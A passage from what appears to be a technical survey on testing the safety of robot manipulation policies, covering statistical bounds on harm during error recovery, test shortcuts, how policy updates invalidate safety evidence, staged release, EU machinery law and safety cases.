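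The policy's own signals can also be slow to compute. Methods that sample many action chunks were too slow for the real-robot tests of Hide-and-Seek. The survey also has no common numerical scale for credibility, so its claim is a judgement about the field rather than a measured relationship. The claim is most useful as a warning about the last two rows of the table, where a score can be high because a model is confidently wrong.

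Researchers often measure a judge by how often it agrees with people, but this figure can be misleading. GE-Sim 2.0, one of the comparisons in the survey, found that a judge's accuracy differed by eight points between recorded videos and videos generated by a world model. People may also be wrong, and few papers report how often they are.

The problem is worse if a policy has trained on the judge's scores, because training rewards any behaviour the judge wrongly accepts. Wan and colleagues propose scoring the policy before and after training with several judges not used in training. If the policy's score rises by 20 points with the training judge but by only 5 with the others, the other judges' scores support only a quarter of the gain.

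### How many recoveries a safety claim needs

Suppose a robot attempts *n* recoveries and none causes harm. If the true chance of harm is *p* per attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*,

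because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 harmless recoveries, the rate could still be 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the robot needs 30,000 recoveries without harm. One harmful attempt raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the requirement grows to about 47,000.

If only 2% of ordinary runs need a recovery, collecting 30,000 recoveries takes 1.5 million runs. At one minute per run, including resetting the table, a single arm would have to run continuously for almost three years. A hundred arms would take about ten days, if all of them ran the same policy.

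It matters whether the target applies to recoveries or runs. If 2% of runs need a recovery, one harm per 10,000 recoveries is one per 500,000 runs. A company that accepts one harm per 10,000 runs would need only 30,000 ordinary runs without harm to show that it meets its target. Only about 600 of those runs would include a recovery, so the rate of harm per recovery could still be 0.5%.

Published tests are far smaller. Yu and Qiu recorded 26 chances for π0.5 to recover on a real arm. They didn't measure harm, but even if none of the 26 had led to any, the upper bound on the harm rate would be 11%.

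The weakest assumption is that the trials are independent. Thirty thousand drops of one bowl on one table mostly repeat the same test. If the danger comes from a feature of the room, such as a shelf at elbow height, 300 drops in each of 100 kitchens provide only 100 independent cases. Completing them all without a failure would show only that fewer than 3% of kitchens have such a problem.

If the judge misses one harm in five, the bound rises to 3/(0.8*n*), and the robot needs 37,500 recoveries. If the judge also wrongly reports harm in 1% of safe recoveries, people have to review about 375 false reports to confirm that the record is clean.

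### Shortcuts

**Recorded failure states.** A test can start from a state recorded just after something has gone wrong, as in LIBERO-Recover. Every run then includes a recovery attempt, so if 2% of ordinary runs need one, the test requires 50 times fewer runs to observe the same number of attempts. In that benchmark, each policy made ten attempts from each of 2,178 states, for a total of 21,780. If all had been harmless, treating them as independent would put the upper bound on the rate of harmful attempts at 1.4 in 10,000. Ten attempts from the same state are closely related, though, and counting each state only once raises the bound to 14 in 10,000.

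Starting a test from a state saved after the failure skips failure detection and whatever the robot did immediately afterwards. The saved state has to include speeds as well as positions, or a rolling bowl will start the test at rest. If the policy uses memory, it also needs the earlier images.

The mix of states in a test set may differ from the mix in ordinary use. Liu and colleagues kept the proportions that their six policies produced, but another policy may fail in other ways. Suppose harm follows 1 in 10,000 simple retries and 20 in 10,000 recoveries in a rearranged scene. A test set split evenly between them gives an average of 10.5 per 10,000. If nine in ten real recoveries are simple retries, the true average is 2.9 per 10,000. Testers can correct for this by weighting each case by how common it is in use, but only if they know those frequencies.

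A recovery test that starts from a recorded failure may begin with a safety rule already broken. Peng and colleagues reject any starting scene that violates the rules they apply at the start, which is sensible for ordinary tasks but would exclude many failure states. A recovery test instead has to count only new violations and existing ones that the robot makes worse.

**Injected drops.** Testers can instead make the robot drop the bowl during an ordinary run, for example by opening the gripper, as the software behind FRBench does. Thirty thousand such runs would take one arm about three weeks. Unlike a recorded state, an injected drop also tests whether the monitor detects the drop.

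Testers can cause a drop by commanding the gripper to open, but this leaves a clean bowl and a working grip. A real slip often has a cause, such as a greasy rim, that is still there at the next attempt, so commanded drops probably make recovery look easier and safer than it is. Their timing can also bias the result. If testers always open the gripper over the middle of the table, they will never see the bowl fall near the edge. Greasing some of the bowls and varying the moment of the drop would be more realistic but slower.

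**Simulation.** A simulator can run many attempts in parallel without breaking anything. Peng and colleagues compared simulated and real results for three policies in 12 matched settings, with 30 simulated and 30 real runs per setting. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but 0.09 for rates of safety violations, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The simulator was therefore useful for predicting which policy would complete more tasks, but not for predicting how often a policy would break a rule.

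Chance could account for part of this. With a true violation rate of 20%, the result from 30 runs typically varies by about 7 percentage points. The real scenes also only approximately matched the simulated ones, and a person judged the real runs while software judged the simulated ones. Still, a developer who wants to rely on simulated harm rates would need much better agreement.

SureSim, another method in Wan and colleagues' survey, uses a few real trials to correct a simulated estimate. It pairs real trials with simulated ones and shifts the simulated result by the average difference. This works well for common outcomes, but not for rare harm. If no harm occurs in either the real or the simulated trials across 200 pairs, the correction is zero. By the same 3/*n* rule, the robot could still cause harm that the simulator misses in up to 1.5% of cases, and more simulated runs would not reduce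 that figure.

Short simulated tasks may also understate the danger. In SafeManip's kitchen tests, the violation rate rose from about 0.03 per opportunity in the shortest tasks to about 0.075 in the longest.

A learned world model can generate the test video, so testers don't have to build a simulated kitchen by hand. The test is valid only if the generated run succeeds or fails as the real one would have. Wan and colleagues warn that a policy can otherwise look better than it is. For example, a model trained mostly on successful runs might show a bowl staying in the gripper when the real robot would have dropped it. Harm that is missing from the training recordings is probably missing from the generated ones too.

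A second model often judges the generated video and adds its own errors. The survey's audit found no measurement of the judge's error on generated video for two of the world-model tests, WorldEval and WorldGym. World models seem useful for finding cases to repeat on a real arm, but not for showing that harm is rarer than 1 in 10,000.

### Splitting the total risk

A harm rate per recovery leaves out failures that the monitor misses and recoveries that the robot didn't need. As in the earlier formula for the share of true alarms, let *p* be the failure rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The risk of harm per run is then

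*R* = *p*(1 − *d*)*h*<sub>missed</sub> + *pdh*<sub>true</sub> + (1 − *p*)*fh*<sub>false</sub>,

where each *h* is the chance of harm after a missed failure, a true alarm or a false alarm. The formula leaves out harm in runs with neither a failure nor an alarm, which needs its own test.

The following values are invented. Failures occur in 2% of runs. Harm follows 1% of missed failures, 0.5% of recoveries after true alarms and 0.2% of recoveries after false ones. The table gives the expected harms per million runs for different alarm thresholds.

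| Alarm threshold | Detected failures | False alarms | Harm: missed failures | Harm: true alarms | Harm: false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 0% | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| High | 60% | 1% | 80 | 60 | 20 | 160 |
| Medium | 80% | 5% | 40 | 80 | 98 | 218 |
| Low | 95% | 20% | 10 | 95 | 392 | 497 |

At the medium threshold, recoveries after false alarms are individually the safest but cause the most harm in total, because about three in four alarms are false, as in the earlier example with the same rates. The robot would cause slightly less harm without a monitor. Detecting more failures increases the harm further.

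These results depend on how often missed failures cause harm. If 5% of missed failures caused harm instead of 1%, perhaps because people often sit at the table, the totals would be 1,000 without a monitor and 480, 378 and 537 with the high, medium and low thresholds. The medium threshold would then be best.

Peng and colleagues found a similar effect. They calculate the overall violation rate as the share of runs in which the arm touches a relevant object, multiplied by the violation rate in those runs. Training reduced the violation rate in runs with contact for all three policies that they tested before and after training. For π0.5, it fell from 54% to 21%, but the share of runs with contact rose from 41% to 84%, so the overall rate fell from 22% to 18%. For SmolVLA, the overall rate rose from 17% to 37% because the policy touched objects much more often.

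Splitting the risk also helps developers decide what to fix. In the invented example, suppose the robot checks whether it is still holding the bowl before it opens its gripper, and this cuts harm after false alarms from 0.2% to 0.02%. The medium-threshold total falls from 218 to about 130. Without this check, making every recovery after a true alarm safe would reduce the total only to 138.

True alarms, missed failures and false alarms need different tests. Testers can use recorded failure states to evaluate recoveries after true alarms. If they deliberately cause drops, they can also measure how many failures the monitor misses and see what happens next. To test false alarms, they can trigger the recovery at random moments in runs that are going well. False alarms are more likely in unusual scenes, such as a cluttered table or a person reaching across it, so testers should also collect those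 scenes and trigger the recovery there.

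## Safety evidence when the policy changes after testing

A test result describes the version of the robot that was tested, but developers keep changing robots afterwards. They retrain the policy on new failures, reword its prompts or switch to a newer planning model. A robot with lasting memory changes even if nobody updates it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that safety claims apply to a specific policy, robot body and set of operating conditions. An update can invalidate those claims even if it makes the robot better at its tasks.

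### What an update invalidates

Suppose retraining cuts drops from 2% of runs to 1%, but the new policy carries the bowl faster and closer to the table edge. If the share of drops that cause harm rises from 0.5% to 2%, the harm from drops doubles, from one case in 10,000 runs to two. The old tests can't show this increase because the old policy rarely dropped anything near the edge. Testing the new policy from the old policy's recorded failures would miss it for the same reason.

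Retraining also affects monitors that read the policy's internal activity, such as SAFE and Hide-and-Seek, because a pattern that used to occur with a secure grasp may now occur with a miss. A monitor that reads the gripper's motor avoids this problem, but it may need a new threshold if the updated policy grips harder.

Even a small change to the control settings can affect safety. *Physical AI* gives the example of learned impedance gains, which set how stiffly the arm resists being pushed. If an update raises the stiffness from 1 newton per millimetre to 4, an arm with a 10-millimetre positioning error presses on the table with 40 newtons instead of 10, even though the controller's structure is unchanged.

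| What changes | What the old tests no longer show | What may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | How often and where the robot drops the bowl, and how it recovers | Force limits built into the arm |
| Stored memory | How the robot responds to a familiar scene | Tests with the same memory contents |
| Prompt | Which actions follow from a given task | Tests of the safety filter alone |
| Planner | Which skills run, in what order and from which positions | Tests of each skill from the positions they covered |

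The components also depend on each other. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou and colleagues argue that developers should assess the policy, the image processing, the monitor and the backup controller together. Suppose the monitor reacts in 0.1 seconds and the backup brakes at 2 metres per second squared. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second then stops in about 11 centimetres. If a new policy moves the arm at 0.8 metres per second, it needs 24 centimetres to stop. A system that switches to the backup 15 centimetres from a glass would therefore stop the arm in time under the old policy but not under the new one, even though nobody has changed the monitor or the backup.

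### When a safety argument survives

A proof about a safety filter should still hold when the policy changes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which it does. The paper is a purely mathematical draft, but it identifies a mistake that is easy to make with robots that retry.

Suppose a filter checks each proposed action separately and wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe ones. If the policy keeps proposing unsafe actions until the filter accepts one, and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.95<sup>*k*</sup> after *k* proposals. That is 40% after ten proposals and 92% after 50. So an update that makes the policy propose ten alternatives instead of one can make the robot much less safe, even if the filter hasn't changed.

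The filter can avoid this problem by computing the whole set of permitted actions at each decision and limiting the chance that the set contains any unsafe action. The policy can then choose from the set in any way. The risk over a run is at most the sum of these chances, plus the chance that the proof behind the backup controller is wrong. If the chance is 0.01% per decision, the sum over 400 decisions is 4%, so the limit per decision has to be very small.

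The policy must also have no way to command the motors except through the filter, and it must not supply information that changes the permitted set. The second condition is hard to meet during a recovery. If the planner chooses to move the glass and turns off the filter's protection for it, the permitted set depends on the planner, and the guarantee no longer holds if the planner changes. The filter would need its own way to determine when touching the glass is acceptable.

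Better policies can't make up for missing information either. Let *a* be the allowed chance that the permitted set contains an unsafe action, *b* the chance that the filter fails to allow a useful one, and δ a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the sensors distinguish two situations that need different decisions. Wan, Xie and colleagues prove that

*a* + *b* + δ ≥ 1.

If a full glass and an empty one look so similar that δ is 0.1, and *a* must not exceed 5%, the filter must block at least 85% of harmless pushes. Only better sensing, such as weighing the glass, can lower that minimum.

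### Releasing a new version

A cautious developer could release an update in six steps:

1. Fix and record the version.
2. Rerun the recovery tests.
3. Recalibrate the alarms, then repeat the tests that involve them.
4. Run the new version alongside the old one without letting it control the robot.
5. Release it to a few machines.
6. Keep the old version ready, with stated conditions for returning to it.

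Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested a similar sequence on simulated manipulation tasks. They ran six rounds of upgrades, some of them deliberately faulty. When every upgrade went straight into use, the robot ended with a success rate of 72.9%, but 60% of the upgrades activated in the last round led to unsafe behaviour. With staged release, success was 67.4% and no activated upgrade was unsafe. A robot that never received an upgrade succeeded 65.5% of the time, so staged release kept only about a quarter of the improvement. These differences in success are small compared with the variation between repeats. The safety benefit is clearer, but its size depends on the faults the researchers chose to introduce.

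The record of the tested version has to include everything that can change the robot's actions, such as weights, prompts, stored memory, alarm thresholds and filter settings. A planner that runs on another company's servers is a particular problem because that company may replace the model even if the robot's developer changes nothing. If the robot's memory grows with use, the system has no single fixed version, but the developer can limit what the memory may contain and test the robot with many different contents.

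After a policy changes, testers need to rerun it from the old failure states, to check that it has not lost a skill, and test it from new ones that the updated policy produces. Retaining skills is not enough for safety. Zhou and colleagues cite simulated tests in which reducing forgetting did not reliably preserve a policy's safety performance. Detecting a modest change also takes many trials. Testers need about 2,300 recoveries with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harm from 1% to 2% of recoveries, at the usual 5% significance level.

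If developers choose between candidate versions with the same tests they use to measure safety, the winner's score overstates how safe it is. Suppose 20 candidates each cause harm in 2% of recoveries, and each is tested on 100 recoveries. The chance that at least one causes no harm in testing, by luck, is 94%. The chosen version therefore needs tests that were not used to choose it.

**Recalibrating the alarms.** Under the conformal rule described earlier, setting a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate requires at least 19 successful runs with the new policy. Zhou and colleagues warn that raising alarm thresholds merely to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety. The conformal rule can also have this effect unintentionally. If the old policy's successful runs scored at most 0.6, and the new policy handles objects more roughly and scores up to 0.8 in its successful runs, the rule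 raises the threshold to 0.8. The false-alarm limit is still 5%, but a run that scores 0.7 no longer triggers an alarm. Developers should therefore remove unsafe successes from the calibration runs and check the new threshold against a fixed set of dangerous runs.

Retraining the monitor raises the same difficulty. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor based on a learned version of the barrier function. In one test system, the machine stayed in its safe region both before and after the update. The alarms came from the learned function alone, and retraining it removed them. In another, the researchers retrained the policy and the function together, and runs from the same starting states then produced no alarms. Either a safer policy or a more lenient monitor would produce this result, so telling them apart requires a separate measurement,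 such as whether the arm left the safe region.

In shadow running, a step before activation, the new policy receives live images and proposes actions while the old policy moves the robot. In tests by Qin and colleagues, shadow running revealed 40% of the problems found before activation, including every case of unstable retrying, which the earlier isolated tests had missed.

Shadow running on a real robot would probably reveal less about recovery. If the old policy drops the bowl, the new policy can propose a first response, but the old one then retrieves the bowl, so the new policy never has to deal with the results of its proposal. At two drops per hundred runs, 1,000 runs would also provide only about 20 first responses to examine.

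**Releasing to a few machines.** Ten robots that each do 200 runs a day need 15 days to complete the 30,000 harmless runs needed to show that the policy meets a limit of one harmful run in 10,000. But if they work in only ten kitchens and none of those has a particular dangerous feature, that feature could still be present in up to 26% of all kitchens.

The records from these robots must include help from people. If the robots complete 95 of 100 runs but people step in during eight, the robots may have completed as few as 87 unaided, and a log without the interventions would not show this. Zhou and colleagues also recommend recording both the actions the policy proposes and those the robot executes, because frequent corrections by a safety filter can make an unsafe policy look safe.

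A developer who rolls back an upgrade should restore the old thresholds, prompts and memory along with the old weights. The switch should happen when the arm is still and the gripper is empty, because the old policy may not be able to continue a movement that the new one began. Qin and colleagues introduced sensor noise, motor delays and other disturbances after activating upgrades. Returning to the previous version restored safe operation in about 80% of attempts, so the robot also needs a safe stop for the other 20%. They estimated from recorded runs, without repeating the full experiment, that skipping the check that an upgrade can be reversed would lower the success rate to 58%.

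Zhou and colleagues also point out that restoring old weights can't repair a worn robot. Suppose the pads on a two-fingered gripper wear smooth, and their friction coefficient falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Holding a 500-gram bowl by friction then takes 6.1 newtons per finger instead of 4.1. A policy that always squeezes with 5 newtons per finger held the bowl during testing but will drop it now. The old test results no longer apply even to the old policy, so the developer has to inspect the gripper and repeat some of the tests.

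The risks also add up when a robot updates itself often. If each weekly update has at most a 0.1% chance of leading to an injury, the chance of an injury from a year of updates is at most 5.2%. Zhou and colleagues note that this sum is valid only if each weekly limit takes the earlier updates into account. They add that a robot may keep an update as the starting point for further learning, but permission to operate with it near people is a separate decision that needs its own evidence.

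### European machinery law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force. Several requirements of the new regulation affect recovery, although it has no section on the subject. Manufacturers must pay particular attention to preventing objects held by a machine from falling. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself after a stop only if this creates no hazard. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must also communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why.

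The Regulation requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to include hazards that are foreseeable as part of the machine's intended evolution. Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying autonomy must meet three further requirements:

- they must not act beyond their defined task and movement space;
- they must be able to record safety-related decisions by software that performs safety functions, and the data must be kept for one year;
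- people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

For all machines, a log of interventions and uploaded versions of safety software must remain available for five years after each upload. A machine must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to its installed software. These rules would help an investigator find out which version was running when an arm hit someone. But the one-year record covers only decisions by safety software, so it need not include the reason the policy reached for the bowl.

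A company that makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties, but the term is defined so narrowly that it is a poor guide to when a developer should repeat the recovery tests. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changes to the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. A planned update to the weights is therefore not a substantial modification, however much it changes the robot's behaviour. An unplanned update that makes the arm rougher may not be one either if slowing the arm is enough to fix the problem.

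A kitchen robot might not fall under the Regulation, because the Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that the EU's laws on electrical and radio equipment already cover. It is unclear whether a general-purpose robot counts as one. The EU's general law on consumer product safety also requires companies to consider a product's evolving and learning functions where relevant.

In July 2026, the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments under which most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, on matters such as quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI are available, manufacturers can use standards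 written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

The new requirements may still not cover the policy that moves the bowl. They apply to high-risk AI systems that are safety components or are themselves machinery products. According to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, the amended definition of a safety component excludes systems used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or general assistance. A learned filter that slows the arm near people is much more likely to qualify as a safety component than a policy that only tidies a table.

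### Does a new plan count as self-evolving?

The Machinery Regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". A company blog post by Cristal Standards (2025) describes considerable debate about the term. On a narrow reading, behaviour evolves only if a change lasts beyond the current run, as when training alters the weights, so a fixed policy whose planner writes new repair steps would not be self-evolving. On a broad reading, the word "logic" includes the plans, so a robot that composes a sequence its makers never tested would count as self-evolving.

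The choice between the two readings matters most for the three additional requirements. Compulsory assessment by an outside body also depends on whether the learning system performs a safety function. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that need this assessment, including self-evolving safety components that use machine learning. Systems built into a machine also need it if they use self-evolving machine learning to perform a safety function, but the assessment then covers only those systems. The table applies both readings to some common designs.

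| Design | Additional requirements for self-evolving machines | Compulsory outside assessment in these categories |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy, planner composes new repairs | Only on the broad reading | No, if neither performs a safety function |
| Policy that retrains during use | Yes | No, if it performs no safety function |
| Learned safety filter with fixed weights | Depends on the reading | Depends on the reading |
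| Learned safety filter that retrains during use | Yes | Yes |

The narrow reading fits the Regulation's references to a "learning phase" and to evolution over a machine's life, but it would treat two robots with similar risks differently. When a planner sends the arm behind the glass for the first time, the movement is untested whether or not any weights have changed. The general duties would still apply to that planner, including the rule that errors in control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. A manufacturer that wants to comply under either reading should set a fixed task and movement space for every plan and keep the decision records.

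### Standards and rules elsewhere

The physical limits in ISO 10218, described earlier, can hold for any policy, but the standard is not a law. A European manufacturer can rely on a standard for a presumption of legal conformity only after the EU's Official Journal has published its reference, and only for the requirements the standard covers. The publication of the revised ISO 10218 in 2025 was therefore separate from its recognition under EU law, and neither approves a particular policy or its later updates.

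Robots that fall when they lose power need different rules. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, such as legged robots. In 2025 it was still a working draft, so manufacturers could not yet certify robots against it. Updating the balance controller on such a robot can invalidate the safety evidence for its backup.

In the United States, employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. ANSI/A3 R15.06, the national standard for industrial robots, adopted the revised ISO 10218 in 2025. Companies that sell consumer products must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission any defect that could create a substantial hazard. These duties apply equally to programmed movements, new plans and retrained policies, but they don't specify which tests a developer should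 repeat after an update.

China's standard for industrial robots, GB 11291, dates from 2011 and 2013 and follows earlier editions of ISO 10218. Those editions came out long before VLAs, so they offer little guidance on testing a VLA after retraining.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. It helps with updates because it links each claim to the tests and assumptions behind it. Part of a case for the bowl might look like this:

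| Claim | Evidence | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| The arm can't press on a hand too hard | Force measurements with the built-in limiter | The limiter, gripper or arm changes |
| The filter stops the arm before it reaches a person | Stopping tests at the highest speed and load | The speed, load, brakes or sensors change |
| Recoveries rarely break the bowl | Recovery tests with one version of the policy | The policy, planner or gripper changes |

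After retraining, the developer has to replace the evidence in the last row and check whether the assumptions in the first two still hold. For example, if the new policy carries heavier bowls, the developer also has to repeat the stopping tests.

AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, explains how to build such an argument for a machine-learning component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. For the bowl, the developer would use the requirements stage to turn "don't break the glass" into requirements that the policy can be tested against. In the data stage, they would check whether the recordings include enough glasses near dropped bowls. After an update, the developer may have to return to any of these stages.

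UL 4600, first published in 2020 and written mainly for self-driving vehicles, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. Under the standard, developers should keep checking the case against measurements from actual use, called safety performance indicators. Suppose a robot arm's safety case includes the assumption that people reach toward the arm in at most 1% of recoveries. If the measured rate is 4%, the developers need to revise the case, even if nobody has been hurt and the software is unchanged.

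AMLAS has at least one complete published example, though for a simpler component. In 2022, Borg and colleagues used it to argue for the safety of SMIRK, a simulated emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians. People can label whether an image contains a pedestrian, so the detector's errors are fairly easy to count. Images can't be labeled this way for a manipulation policy, because the same grasp may be safe or unsafe depending on what the arm and the bowl do over the next few seconds. If a planner can also compose new repairs, the safety case needs claims that hold for every plan the robot is allowed to carry out, such as a maximum force or a region the arm can't enter, because a list of tested plans won't cover the new ones.
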